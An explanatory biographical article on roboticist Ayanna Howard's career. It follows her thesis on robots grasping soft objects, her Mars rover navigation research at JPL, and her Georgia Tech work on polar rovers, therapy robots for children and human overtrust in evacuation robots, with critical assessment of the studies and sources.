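# The career of Ayanna Howard: NASA, Georgia Tech, Ohio State and Spelman College

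## Education and doctoral research on handling soft objects (to 1999)

Ayanna Howard (born 1972) is an American roboticist and the president of Spelman College, a historically Black college for women in Atlanta. Her research runs from planetary rovers to therapy robots for children and the trust people place in machines. She studied computer engineering at Brown University and electrical engineering at the University of Southern California (USC), where she wrote a doctoral thesis on how a robot can pick up soft things. Her main posts up to December 2026:

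- **June 1993 to June 2005:** NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, as computer scientist, information systems engineer (from January 1997), robotics researcher (from February 1999) and senior robotics researcher (from September 2002). From September 2003 she was also a deputy manager in the chief scientist's office.
- **July 2005 to early 2021:** Georgia Tech, where she arrived as an associate professor and founded the Human-Automation Systems (HumAnS) Lab. She chaired the School of Interactive Computing from January 2018.
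- **September 2013:** founder and chief technology officer of Zyrobotics, a maker of educational products for children with disabilities.
- **March 2021 to July 2026:** dean of engineering at Ohio State University.
- **Since 1 August 2026:** president of Spelman College.

The dates up to 2019 come from Howard's CV, Howard (2019). Brown University's *Ayanna Howard ’93 named Dean of Engineering at Ohio State* gives the date she started at Ohio State. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ayanna M. Howard* lists her at Spelman, while USC's *Ayanna Howard MS ’94, PhD ’99* still lists her as a dean in Ohio.

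A few terms recur throughout her career. A robot has autonomy to the extent that it can sense, decide and act without a person directing each step. A vacuum cleaner that steers itself around chairs has some autonomy, unlike a remote-controlled toy car. A neural network is a program that learns a relation between inputs and outputs from examples. It consists of simple units joined by adjustable weights, and training it means repeatedly comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Human-robot interaction, the field of much of Howard's later work, is the study of how people and robots work together and respond to each other. It plays almost no part in her thesis, where the robots handle only bags.

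### Degrees

Howard received her bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Brown in May 1993. According to Issitt's profile *Howard, Ayanna*, which draws on a 2007 interview with her, she had first planned to become a doctor and specialize in replacing limbs. High-school biology put her off, and she realized that her interest in artificial limbs was in their mechanics and control.

At USC she earned a master's degree in December 1994 and a doctorate in May 1999, both in electrical engineering, with a doctoral minor in computer science. Issitt dates the master's to 1997, but her CV and USC's class year both give 1994. Her thesis advisor was George A. Bekey, an engineering professor at USC.

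Howard completed her last degree, an MBA with a concentration in strategy, at Claremont Graduate University in May 2005. In the university's *Blazing Trails in Robotics, AI, and Leadership*, she says she pursued it because she got top marks for her own work at NASA but was falling short as a supervisor.

### The JPL start date and the Axcelis story

Sources give three different years for Howard's start at JPL. NASA's *Brainy 'Bots* (2001), Brown and USC give 1993, while a 2003 JPL press release about an award gives 1991. In ACM SIGAI's *Interview with Ayanna Howard* (2017), Howard herself counts her time there from 1990.

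The same interview clears most of this up, because Howard describes starting as a summer intern and becoming a computer scientist after college. Issitt lists internships in the summers of 1990, 1991 and 1992. This fits her account in Black Enterprise's *Meet Dr. Ayanna Howard* that she began after her freshman year and had to learn Pascal and database software. In the third summer, JPL had her design her first neural network. Her CV lists the staff job as starting in June 1993, a month after graduation, which agrees with the account in The HistoryMakers (2016), an oral history archive, that JPL hired her as a computer scientist when she graduated.

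The first internship was therefore in 1990, and the job began in 1993. The 1991 date matches neither and may be a mistake. She kept working at JPL while she studied at USC, part-time according to *Woman and the Machine* (Soochan, 2024), a profile for the Association for Women in Science.

The story of her early job at Axcelis, a Seattle software company, holds up less well. Corey and Druhora (2016), in *USC Viterbi alumna designs thinking robots and NASA rovers*, write that after Brown she headed the software team there and coded the first commercial genetic algorithm package. (A genetic algorithm searches for a good solution by keeping a population of candidates, recombining the better ones and adding random changes.)

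Howard's timeline doesn't fit a job at Axcelis. In August 1990, the New York Times' *What's the Best Answer?* covered Evolver, an Axcelis program that applied principles of natural selection to spreadsheet models. Howard had then finished one year of college and had an internship in Pasadena that summer. Three years later she joined the JPL staff within about a month of leaving Brown, and her CV doesn't list Axcelis among her industry posts.

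The only support is Wellfound's *Dr Ayanna Howard*, an unverified profile on a job site, which lists Axcelis among her past employers without dates. She may well have worked on a later version of Evolver or on another Axcelis product, but she can't have created Evolver after graduating in 1993, because it already existed.

### What the thesis was about

The thesis, *Recursive Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation*, concerns objects that change shape when a robot grips them. The robots in Howard's experiments had flat plates for hands. Corey and Druhora mistakenly describe the thesis as designing robotic hands that could bend, twist and change shape.

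Howard and Bekey described the research in two conference papers. *Recursive Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation* (1997) tested the idea only in simulation. *Intelligent Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation* (1999) added real robot arms and a neural network. A journal version of the 1999 paper followed in August 2000.

Howard and Bekey began with the criticism that most robots of the time were designed as if objects were rigid. A robot can work out in advance where and how hard to grip a box that keeps its shape, but a bag of sand gives way under the grip. Earlier researchers had made progress on soft materials, but their methods were limited. One Stanford system could control how an object deformed, but only if the object flexed in just one way and engineers supplied a model of it beforehand. Howard and Bekey wanted a robot that could find out for itself how soft an object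 was.

They considered only objects that change in both shape and volume under pressure, such as a rubber ball or a filled bag. They excluded cloth sheets, steel beams and glass plates, as well as anything that stays crushed after being squeezed.

Soochan writes that the AIDS epidemic spurred the project and that the aim was a robot to sort hospital waste. Neither paper mentions hospitals or describes any sorting or tests on waste. The closest either comes to an application is a remark in the 1997 paper that a factory might weigh an object as it moves down an assembly line. Bekey told Corey and Druhora that he had pitched the topic to Howard. Both accounts could be true, since an advisor can suggest a problem that a student has her own reasons to care about, and conference papers often leave such reasons out. However, the evidence for the hospital-waste motive is a profile written 25 years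 later.

### How the method works

Howard and Bekey treated a soft object as a three-dimensional grid of particles, each joined to its neighbors by damped springs. The spring pushes back in proportion to how far someone compresses it. The damper resists in proportion to how fast. Engineers call this pairing the Kelvin model. For each particle, Newton's law gives, in simplified form:

m·a + A·v + D·d = f

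Here m is the particle's mass, a is its acceleration, d is the change in the springs' length, v is the rate of that change, and f is the external force. D, the paper's "deformability coefficient", and A, the damping coefficient, describe the material. D's name is a little misleading, because a *higher* value means a stiffer object.

To find D, the robots press on the object and divide the force by the displacement. To find A, they press again, subtract the force due to the springs, and divide the remaining force by the speed of the displacement.

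What the robot needs in the end is the lifting force, the smallest squeeze that lets it pick the object up without dropping it. Howard and Bekey split this into two parts:

lifting force = force needed for a rigid object of the same weight + extra force to make up for deformation

The extra term has no ready formula, so the robots learn it by trial and error, in a procedure called iterative lifting. With the physical system it went like this:

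1. A pair of cameras measures the object and finds its position.
2. Two robot arms place their flat plates against opposite sides and squeeze three times, while force sensors in the wrists record the push. From these readings the program calculates D and A.
3. The arms press with the force that would be enough for a rigid object, and try to rise by half the object's height.
4. The cameras check whether the object came along. If it slipped, the arms go back, add 20% to the force and try again.
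5. When the object stays in the grip, the program records that force as the lifting force.

No person steps in along the way, so within this one narrow task the system was autonomous.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bag behaves like a single spring and damper. When the plates press with 6 newtons, the sides give by 2 centimeters, so D is 3 newtons per centimeter. In a moving squeeze, the sensors read 7 newtons when the sides have again given by 2 centimeters and are moving at 1 centimeter per second. The spring accounts for 6 of those newtons and the damper for the other 1, so A is 1 newton per centimeter per second.

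To lift the bag, the arms first squeeze it with 10 newtons, the force a rigid object of the same weight would need, and it slips. It slips again at 12 newtons but holds at 14.4. The program records 14.4 newtons, which includes 4.4 for the bag's softness. The true minimum lies somewhere between 12 and 14.4, so the recorded value could be too high by almost 20%.

Each object handled this way gives one row in a table, listing its weight, D, A and lifting force. In 1997 the learning consisted entirely of this table. The simulated robot measured an object, looked up the matching row and applied the stored force, which works only for objects already in the table. The early simulation also simplified the problem in other ways. The object was uniform throughout, with equal sides and perfectly linear springs that had no damping.

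The 1999 version restored damping and used a neural network to fill the gaps between rows. Given the weight, D and A of an object the robots have never lifted, the network estimates the force. Howard had meanwhile been working with neural networks at JPL. Her CV lists a 1998 conference paper, written with two colleagues, on using one to detect targets automatically.

### The tests

For the physical test, Howard and Bekey used four cloth bags, one filled with sponge, one with cotton, one with sand and one with water. They simulated the same objects by adapting other researchers' model of a soft robot fingertip pressing on a hard surface. The physical and simulated lifting forces differed by at most 14%.

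This is a decent result for the equipment. The arms could hold their plates only approximately parallel, and the lifting force went up in steps of 20%, so the 14% gap is smaller than one step. But the robots were compared with the paper's own simulation, and nobody independently measured the true minimum force. Four bags is also a very small sample, all four had a cloth surface, and the paper gives no count of repeated trials.

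The network had three inputs (weight, D and A), two hidden nodes and one output, the lifting force. Howard and Bekey trained it on 40 simulated cases and tested it on 33 others. The largest error was below 14.8%.

All 73 cases came from the simulation, so this test shows that the network could learn the simulation's behavior, not that it could predict the force for a real bag. The reported error on the test cases was lowest after 1,000 rounds of training. If that stopping point was chosen by looking at the test cases, as the wording suggests, the 14.8% figure somewhat understates the network's error on new cases. A third set of cases, kept aside until the end, would have removed this doubt.

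They proposed a fairly modest role for the network. With more accurate equipment, they wrote, its estimate could serve as the first attempt, and iterative lifting would only have to correct the remaining error. That seems sensible for a predictor that can be off by a seventh. The broader claim that the method needs no prior knowledge of the object is a stretch, because the robot still had to be given the object's weight.

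The experiments show that two arms can squeeze an unfamiliar bag, learn something about its softness and find a grip that holds. They don't show how often this would work on the "large class of object types" in the paper's abstract, or on anything slippery, lopsided or torn. Bekey later called the experiments "unprecedented and complex" and told Corey and Druhora that Howard had designed them on her own. He was her advisor and was quoted in a university profile, so his praise calls for some caution, though he and Howard had also described three-dimensional soft objects as one of the least studied problems in robotics.

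Engineers have since largely moved from hand-built spring models to learning from data. In 2025, companies such as Physical Intelligence and Figure showed robots folding laundry using large neural networks trained on camera images and human demonstrations.

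## Rover navigation research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (to 2005)

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so operators can't steer a rover there in real time. They usually send it commands once per Martian day and get its pictures back at the end of the day. If a drive goes beyond the ground shown in the last pictures, the rover has to judge unfamiliar terrain by itself or stop and wait. Howard and her colleagues said in a NASA feature carried by SpaceNews (2001) that their ultimate goal was "putting a robot on Mars and walking away".

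Howard joined JPL's Telerobotics Research and Applications Group in February 1999, three months before she received her doctorate. The group's supervisor was Homayoun Seraji, a control engineer who had taught in Iran before coming to JPL in 1985. According to Soochan, Seraji asked Howard to lead the design of an AI navigation system for the next generation of Mars rovers. Years later she asked him why, and he said she was always the first to challenge the team's approach with a "but". That anecdote comes from her memory, but a 2002 JPL profile, also in SpaceNews, supports the account of her role. It lists her as principal investigator (project leader) of the Safe Rover Navigation Task, which aimed to let rovers cross long stretches of difficult ground safely and independently.

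The central concept was the traversability index, which Seraji published as sole author in 1999. It rates how safely a robot can cross a patch of ground as low, medium or high. Howard was then first author of several papers on getting this rating from camera images, which suggests that the vision work was largely hers.

### Fuzzy logic

An ordinary program sorts measurements with sharp cutoffs. If "sloped" begins at 15 degrees, a slope of 14.9 degrees counts as flat, so a tiny camera error can change the robot's decision. Fuzzy logic applies rules to graded categories, so ground can be partly "rough" and partly "smooth". Lotfi Zadeh introduced the underlying idea, the fuzzy set, in 1965.

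Each category has a membership function, a curve that gives every measurement a degree of membership between 0 and 1. A slope of 12 degrees might be 0.6 "flat" and 0.4 "sloped". The program then applies rules such as "if the ground is flat and smooth, traversability is high", weighting each rule by how well the measurements meet its conditions. Several rules can apply at once, and a last step, defuzzification, merges their results into one number because a motor can't act on a description such as "fairly slow".

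The NASA feature in SpaceNews explains this with a tree that has a 78% chance of being "tall". This is a common mistake, because 0.78 expresses how well the word "tall" fits the tree, not a probability, and it applies even when the tree's height is known exactly.

This approach is appealing for rovers because engineers can write rules much as an experienced off-road driver would explain them. Small measurement errors then usually change the result slightly instead of reversing it.

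### From pictures to a rating

Seraji and Howard (2002) set out the complete method in *Behavior-Based Robot Navigation on Challenging Terrain*. The software extracts the ground's roughness, slope and discontinuity from the pictures.

To judge roughness, the system detects objects that differ from the ground surface and treats them as rocks. It classifies ground with a few small rocks as "smooth", ground with many small rocks or a few large ones as "rough", and ground with many large rocks as "rocky". To estimate slope, a neural network trained on pictures of known slopes uses matching points from two cameras.

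Cliffs and ravines need separate treatment, because the ground can be perfectly flat right up to the drop. The software therefore also looks for a gap between neighboring areas of ground. A large gap is a large discontinuity, and the rating is then low whatever the other two values are. Otherwise these rules apply:

| Slope | Smooth | Rough | Rocky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | High | Medium | Low |
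| Sloped | Medium | Low | Low |
| Steep | Low | Low | Low |

Seraji and Howard give the example of flat, smooth ground with a few large rocks. Because the rocks are "large" and "few", the ground counts as "rough", and ground that is "flat" and "rough" gets a medium rating. If this ground lies straight ahead, the terrain rules set a slow speed.

Most older methods fitted a flat plane to the measured points of the terrain and used the leftover error as the roughness. If 95 of 100 points lie on level ground and 5 lie on scattered rocks half a meter high, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the best plane is about 11 centimeters, the same as for ground that lies 11 centimeters above or below the plane at every point. Plane fitting would rate this ground as hard to cross, although a rover could steer between the rocks.

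It's a fair criticism, but Seraji and Howard only argued for it and didn't test a plane-fitting robot on the same ground for comparison. Their rules also varied between versions. In a 2001 version, which Howard wrote with other colleagues, ground with few small and few large rocks counts as "smooth", so the same example would get a high rating.

### Three behaviors, one command

The rating is an input to one of three "behaviors", small sets of rules that each compute a speed and a turn:

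- **Traverse terrain** compares the ratings of seven sectors around the front of the robot and turns toward the best one, with a preference for going straight. If the ground ahead rates low the speed is "stop", if medium "slow", and if high "fast".
- **Avoid obstacles** works the same way, but with distances to the nearest obstacle in place of ratings.
- **Seek goal** turns the robot toward its destination and slows it down on arrival. Far from the goal it has no influence on speed.

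These outputs often conflict, since the goal may lie to the right and the safe ground to the left. Seraji and Howard rejected a fixed order of priority, under which the robot might dodge a rock by turning away from its goal for no good reason. They used weights that change with the situation. The terrain weight rises when the ground ahead is bad, and the obstacle weight rises when something is close. The goal weight stays the same, so on safe, open ground the goal dominates. In simplified form, the final speed is a weighted average:

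speed = Σ(w · A · v) / Σ(w · A)

Here v is the typical speed of a category such as "slow", A measures how strongly the rules support that category, and w is the weight of the behavior. For the ground with a few large rocks, suppose "slow" means 10 centimeters per second and "fast" means 30. The terrain behavior's output is "slow", with a weight of 1. No obstacle is near, so the obstacle behavior's output is "fast", with a weight of 0.25. If A is equal for both, the speed is (10 + 7.5) / 1.25 = 14 centimeters per second.

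Averaging is dangerous for turns because if hard left and hard right are equally good ways around a boulder, their average is straight into it. When support is split between left and right, the program drops the weaker side and averages what remains. In an exact tie, it picks a side arbitrarily.

### Tests in the river bed

*Real-Time Assessment of Terrain Traversability for Autonomous Rover Navigation* (Howard and Seraji, 2000) describes a test of an earlier version in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor area that imitates planetary terrain. That version had no obstacle avoidance yet, and the robot towed its computer in a trailer.

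For the 2002 paper, Seraji and Howard tested their method in simulations and the laboratory, then in the dry river bed next to JPL. They used a commercial robot, the Pioneer All-Terrain, and added a 333-megahertz PC processor and six cameras on a raised platform. Seven sonars measured the distance to obstacles. The cameras covered three wide sectors instead of the full method's seven, and the robot stopped every eight meters to assess the next stretch of terrain.

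In the most convincing test, a cluster of rocks lay between the robot and a goal ten meters away. With the terrain behavior off, the robot drove into the cluster, moved slowly to the middle and stopped when its sonars detected rocks in front and on both sides. With the behavior on, it rated the cluster as hard to cross and drove around it. Only the terrain behavior differed between the two runs, so the first failed because sonar alone detected the danger too late. In another test the goal lay beyond a cliff edge, and the robot turned away and stopped.

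Seraji and Howard ran ten scenarios five times each and reported these averages:

- success rate: 80%, leaving aside the cliff test, where the goal was out of reach
- speed: 20 centimeters per second
- distance: 35 meters
- time: 3 minutes

This was respectable for a research prototype in 2002, but far short of what a mission needs. If each drive has an 80% chance of success, a robot will complete five in a row only about a third of the time. The scoring was also a bit loose. A run counted as a success when the robot's own position estimate put it at the goal, and as a failure when it ended more than a meter from the goal. A robot that had lost track of its position could meet both conditions, and Seraji and Howard don't explain which took precedence.

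The researchers traced the failures to three causes. The robot steered by skidding its wheels and worked out its position by counting wheel turns, so slipping wheels threw off its heading, sometimes badly after about 20 meters. Heavy shadows distorted the terrain ratings, and in some runs every direction looked unsafe and the robot stopped. Sonar missed some rocks with sharp corners, so the robot drove straight at them. Only the shadow problem concerns the new terrain rating itself.

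Seraji and Howard also acknowledged that the robot could still drive into a large dead end, such as a box canyon, because it could judge only the next eight meters. Avoiding such dead ends takes a map, and better sensors of the same kind wouldn't be enough. *Integrating Terrain Maps Into a Reactive Navigation Strategy* (Howard, Werger and Seraji, 2006) described a version that combined route planning over a wider area with the local camera-based rules. A related program by the three, summarized in Tech Briefs, divided the terrain into a grid of traversability ratings, discarded unsafe stretches and ranked the remaining routes by difficulty.

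### Human judgment and rover safety

Howard studied how well rules that imitate a driver match one, working with Edward Tunstel, a JPL engineer who worked on rover safety, and two engineers from the University of Idaho. In *Enhancing Fuzzy Robot Navigation Systems by Mimicking Human Visual Perception* (2001), they had an expert rate 17 pictures of natural terrain from 0 (hardly crossable) to 10. An optimization program then adjusted the boundaries of the fuzzy categories to bring the robot's ratings closer to the expert's.

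Tuning improved the match between the expert and the robot by 15%. Almost all of the adjustment was in the roughness categories, and the slope categories barely changed. The team repeated the exercise with processed pictures, which held roughly the information that the robot used. The expert and the robot then agreed more closely from the start, and tuning improved the match by 16%. Howard and colleagues concluded that it may be necessary to restrict what the human teacher sees.

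That makes sense for training, but it doesn't make the robot a better judge of terrain. If the expert needs the full picture to rate a slope correctly, hiding half of it only lowers the standard. The paper also reports no tests on pictures other than the 17, so the gains may not carry over to new terrain.

*Rule-Based Reasoning and Neural Network Perception for Safe Off-Road Robot Mobility* (Tunstel, Howard and Seraji, 2002) addresses two other dangers, tipping over and losing grip. The robot used a tilt sensor and 15 fuzzy rules to slow down gradually as it leaned, well before the angle became critical. A camera pointed at the ground just ahead, and a neural network classified small samples of its images as sand, gravel or compacted soil. The robot slowed down on surfaces with poor grip.

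These limits didn't enter the weighted average. The robot always took the lowest of the three speeds:

speed = min(navigation speed, safe speed for tilt, safe speed for grip)

This is a sensible design, because in an average a strong pull toward the goal could outweigh a warning about tipping over.

The network learned from 400 image samples and correctly classified 96% of 400 others. The paper doesn't say whether some of the test samples came from the same photographs as the training samples. If they did, the 96% figure overstates the network's accuracy. Shadows caused errors here too. In the driving tests, the robot lifted a wheel at one spot when driving without the tilt rules, but kept all its wheels on the ground there when using the rules. It also slowed down when it moved from hard soil to gravel, but Tunstel and colleagues don't report how much this reduced wheel slip.

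### What SmartNav was

Profiles of Howard often credit her with a Mars rover named SmartNav. Corey and Druhora write that she developed it for NASA and that it can explore Mars without human control. USC calls it "an autonomous, next-generation Mars rover". Readers could easily conclude from these descriptions that SmartNav went to Mars.

In 2004, Time's *Ayanna Howard* described SmartNav as a prototype the size of a lawn mower and pictured it on a mock Martian landscape at JPL. Its controller was a neural network that could tell sand, concrete and gravel apart. The network closely resembles the surface classifier in Howard's work with Tunstel, so SmartNav was probably the test robot of the Safe Rover Navigation Task or a successor to it. JPL (2004) captioned a photograph of Howard with "a SmartNav rover she built". Her Defense Science Board (2023) biography has the most accurate wording,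 which is that she worked on technologies for future Mars rover missions.

There is no evidence that any of Howard's code flew on a mission. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, and that September JPL was still describing her navigation software for Mars as work in progress. Howard lists nine innovations that NASA offered for licensing, most of them software, but doesn't link any of them to a flight. The fuzzy navigation program is among the nine.

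The rovers that landed on Mars in 2004 used other software. Biesiadecki and Maimone (2006) explain in *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* that operators could command each drive directly or leave tasks such as interpreting the terrain to the rover. The software interpreted terrain by measuring the shape of the ground with stereo cameras and checking for steps, tilt and roughness. Seraji and Howard had criticized this approach, listing earlier work by Mark Maimone and two co-authors among the plane-fitting methods they wanted to improve on.

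Rover navigation is still based on geometry. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, uses a system called AutoNav. According to JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover 'Takes the Wheel'* (2021), AutoNav can build 3D maps of the ground ahead, find hazards and plan a way around them while the rover is moving. Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometer wide in roughly a third of the time earlier NASA rovers would have needed, according to *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* (2023).

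In December 2025, JPL also tested generative AI for choosing a route's waypoints, which human planners normally do. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that Perseverance drove 210 meters on one such plan and 246 meters on another two days later. The Robot Report describes the two drives as demonstrations, so the rover doesn't normally travel this way yet.

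Later researchers at JPL shared Howard's interest in the ground's appearance as well as its shape. In slides from a project that ended in 2021, JPL engineers contrasted the rover's purely geometric view of Mars with a human's, which also includes texture. They were working on a terrain classifier to close that gap. Howard's group had built a small one two decades earlier, but nothing suggests that the later project drew on it.

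### Recognition and a management post

In 2001, before the main field tests were published, Howard received the Lew Allen Award, which a SpaceNews profile describes as JPL's highest honor for early-career achievement. In 2003 MIT Technology Review named her one of its 100 top young innovators, and JPL gave her its Edward Stone Award for the best journal publication. NASA also gave her Space Act Awards for two pieces of software, a route-planning interface in 2003 and a fuzzy logic engine in 2004.

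From September 2003 to June 2005, Howard was also deputy manager of the Strategic University Research Partnership Office, part of JPL's Office of the Chief Scientist. She then left for Georgia Tech and began adapting her terrain research to robots for polar ice.

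## Research at Georgia Tech on polar robots, children's therapy and human trust (2005 to 2021)

Howard started at Georgia Tech in July 2005 as an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering and set up the HumAnS Lab. One of her early projects there, a robot for remote ice fields, resembled her rover work at JPL. The lab later worked on robots that operate next to people.

### The SnoMotes

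Derrick Lampkin, a Penn State geographer who studies ice sheets, took his measurements from satellites and ground-based weather stations. The Engineer reported that he wanted readings from many points on the ice at once, which a group of small rovers could provide. Another reason to use robots is that collecting such data by hand can be dangerous, according to NASA's *Autonomous Sensor Web Project*.

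Howard's team built the rovers, called SnoMotes, from toy snowmobiles. The rovers were about two feet (60 centimeters) long, carried cameras and weather sensors, and drove without remote control. Magnus Egerstedt, another Georgia Tech engineer, worked on the project with Howard, Lampkin, and Howard's doctoral students Stephen Williams and Lonnie Parker.

Howard's Mars software had assessed the ground largely by its rocks, but on a glacier the rocks may lie under several feet of snow. Machine Design's *Toy Snowmobiles-Turned-Robots Track Climate Conditions on Ice* reports that her students found that snow banks form visible lines. A SnoMote could track these lines with its cameras to estimate how far, how fast and in which direction it had moved.

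The robots also had to divide the measuring spots among themselves. In one method, they held an auction in which each robot's bid depended on how close it was to the spot and how well its instruments were working. If a spot needed a wind reading and the nearer of two SnoMotes had a broken wind sensor, the farther one should win. In the other method, the robots kept fixed places in a net pattern that stretched to fit the target area.

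Matt Heavner, an environmental scientist at the University of Alaska Southeast, hosted the first Alaskan test in June 2008. The team released three SnoMotes on the Mendenhall Glacier in Juneau, among deep snow, crevices and "sun cups", rough hollows that form when the sun partly melts the surface. Before it had finished analyzing the data, the team reported that the robots crossed the ground without difficulty and stayed in contact with the base camp.

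In 2010 the team was preparing another trial in Alaska, this time partly to test communication. A robot in Greenland or Antarctica may get a satellite link only once a day, so the SnoMotes had to store their readings and send them in batches.

Howard hoped SnoMotes would rove Antarctica, but there is no evidence that any of them ever went there. A summer test on a glacier at the edge of Juneau was also much less demanding than months alone on an ice sheet would be.

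### Games and a robot coach for children

Howard's lab also worked on assistive technology, devices and software that help people with disabilities do things that would otherwise be difficult or impossible. One project was for children with cerebral palsy, a group of movement disorders caused by damage to the developing brain. Therapy for their arms is very repetitive, and a game can make it less tedious. Howard's main partners were Yu-Ping Chen, a physical therapy researcher at Georgia State University, and Sergio García-Vergara, a student in her lab.

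Their game, Super Pop VR, had children reach for virtual bubbles while the system tracked their arms. It recorded the time, average speed and path of each reach. It also counted "movement units", the separate bursts of speeding up and slowing down in each reach, which are few when the reach is smooth.

The program judged the path against an ideal curve between two points, which it calculated using the length of the child's arm, its starting position and the target's position. The alternative was to use recordings of other people's movements as the standard, but the team estimated that such models typically had errors of 14% to 67%.

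In *Effect of feedback from a socially interactive humanoid robot on reaching kinematics* (2018), the team added a small humanoid robot called Darwin as a coach. Seven children with mild cerebral palsy and ten without it played seven games each. The first two games set each child's baseline time for a reach. In the next three, Darwin gave spoken feedback to get the child to complete each reach in 80% of that time, and in the last two it gave no feedback.

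With Darwin's feedback, the children moved faster and met the target more often than at baseline, and the improvement remained after the feedback stopped. These results are encouraging for a pilot study, but no group played the same seven games without Darwin, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The study also can't show whether a robot works better than a recorded voice, or whether faster reaching in a game helps a child get dressed.

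An earlier pilot tested whether families could use the measuring system at home. Three children with cerebral palsy were to play a commercial video game for half an hour, five days a week, for eight weeks, and Super Pop VR measured their reaching before, during and after. All three completed the measurements, which shows that the equipment works at home, but the sample was too small to show whether the therapy works. Howard had meanwhile founded her company, Zyrobotics.

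### Would people follow a robot out of a fire?

A robot coach is useful only if people follow its instructions. Howard worked with Paul Robinette and Alan Wagner to study the risks of people doing so. Robinette was a doctoral student advised by Howard and Wagner, and he completed his doctorate in December 2015. Wagner was a research engineer at the Georgia Tech Research Institute and later moved to Penn State.

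Howard's group used emergency evacuation to study trust in robots because the stakes are high and success is easy to define. *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, an early study by Robinette and Howard, took 15 volunteers through seven simulated evacuations each. The group then tested how a robot should give directions. Movement alone wasn't clear enough, but a changeable sign and several arms worked well, according to Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*.

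In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) next tested what happens when a robot guide performs badly. Online participants had to escape from two virtual mazes, choosing before each one whether to use a robot guide. A good robot could find the exit in 30 seconds. One bad robot took 90 seconds, and another led people to a corner with no exit and stopped.

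Self-reported trust dropped by 53% after poor guidance. It also correlated fairly closely with people's decisions to use the robot (0.745, where 1 is a perfect match). In an earlier pilot run, the team tested a robot that searched everywhere except near the exit. They had to drop this type of failure, partly because some people followed the robot for more than 15 minutes.

Robinette and colleagues submitted the maze paper in March 2015, and it came out in 2017. In between, Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Howard and Wagner published *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), which reports the experiment that made this research widely known. The experiment used a real robot and real smoke. Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants.

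The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and used 26 of them in the main experiment. They received $10 each and didn't know there would be an emergency. Each followed a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* explains that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. The experiment therefore tested the people, not the robot's autonomy.

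For 13 of the 26 volunteers, the robot drove efficiently to the conference room. For the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In the conference room, with the door closed, the volunteers completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in another direction and was marked with exit signs.

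All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. (Computerworld mistakenly wrote that all 26 had seen it enter the wrong room.) Robinette said the team "absolutely didn't expect this".

All 13 participants followed the robot, which is striking but doesn't mean that everyone would. If only 80% of people were inclined to follow a robot that had failed them, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in 18.

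The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-ups:

- **Broken robot (5 people):** the robot failed on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. All five followed it in the emergency anyway.
- **Immobilized robot (5 people):** the robot was stuck in place.
- **Wrong directions (6 people):** during the emergency, the robot pointed to a dark room that furniture partly blocked. Gizmodo reported that two people squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood by the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

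The researchers later wrote that 95% of participants had either followed the robot or stayed beside it. That fits 40 of the 42, everyone except the two who walked out. According to the paper's abstract, "the majority" of people sent toward the dark room didn't leave the way they had come in. This is true, but that majority was four people.

### Trust in the robot or in the experiment?

The volunteers had agreed to follow a robot around a university building for $10, and may well have kept following it because that seemed to be the job. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several possible explanations that the researchers themselves gave: the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Wagner also reported that the volunteers gave the emergency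 low scores for realism.

The researchers favored the explanation that the robot had become an "authority figure", which people under time pressure are inclined to obey. Wagner supported this by noting that the volunteers said they trusted the robot, that they became noticeably more confused, and that few of them saw the exit sign. Most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to mislead them.

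This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because people who have just followed a lost robot through smoke have good reason to come up with a sensible motive. The follow-up with the dark room is somewhat better evidence. Volunteers who were only obeying the experimenters should have gone wherever the robot pointed, and two of the six refused, although two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

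The contrast with the maze study doesn't settle it either. People gave up on a bad guide in the online mazes, but nobody did in the smoke-filled hallway. A real emergency might make people keep following any guide, but the hallway also had experimenters nearby and the mazes didn't, so either difference could explain the result.

Following the robot may have been reasonable. As Gizmodo pointed out, the volunteers could have assumed that the robot had information about which exit was closer to the fire. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still have a working link to the fire alarm.

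Testing people who don't know they are in an experiment avoids this objection. Serena Booth and colleagues did this in a study published in 2017, in which a robot asked passers-by to let it into a Harvard dormitory through a locked door. Among people on their own, 16 of 21 helped when the robot seemed to be delivering food, compared with 3 of 16 when it didn't. Of 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. So people can trust a robot too much even without an experimenter to please, but they also respond to whether it has a plausible reason to be there.

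Wagner's group at Penn State has continued the evacuation studies. In a simulation he describes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), 75% of people followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit. This fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, and to less than 12% if they also saw a crowd running the other way. He acknowledged in the paper that data from an unconvincing staged emergency are of uncertain value.

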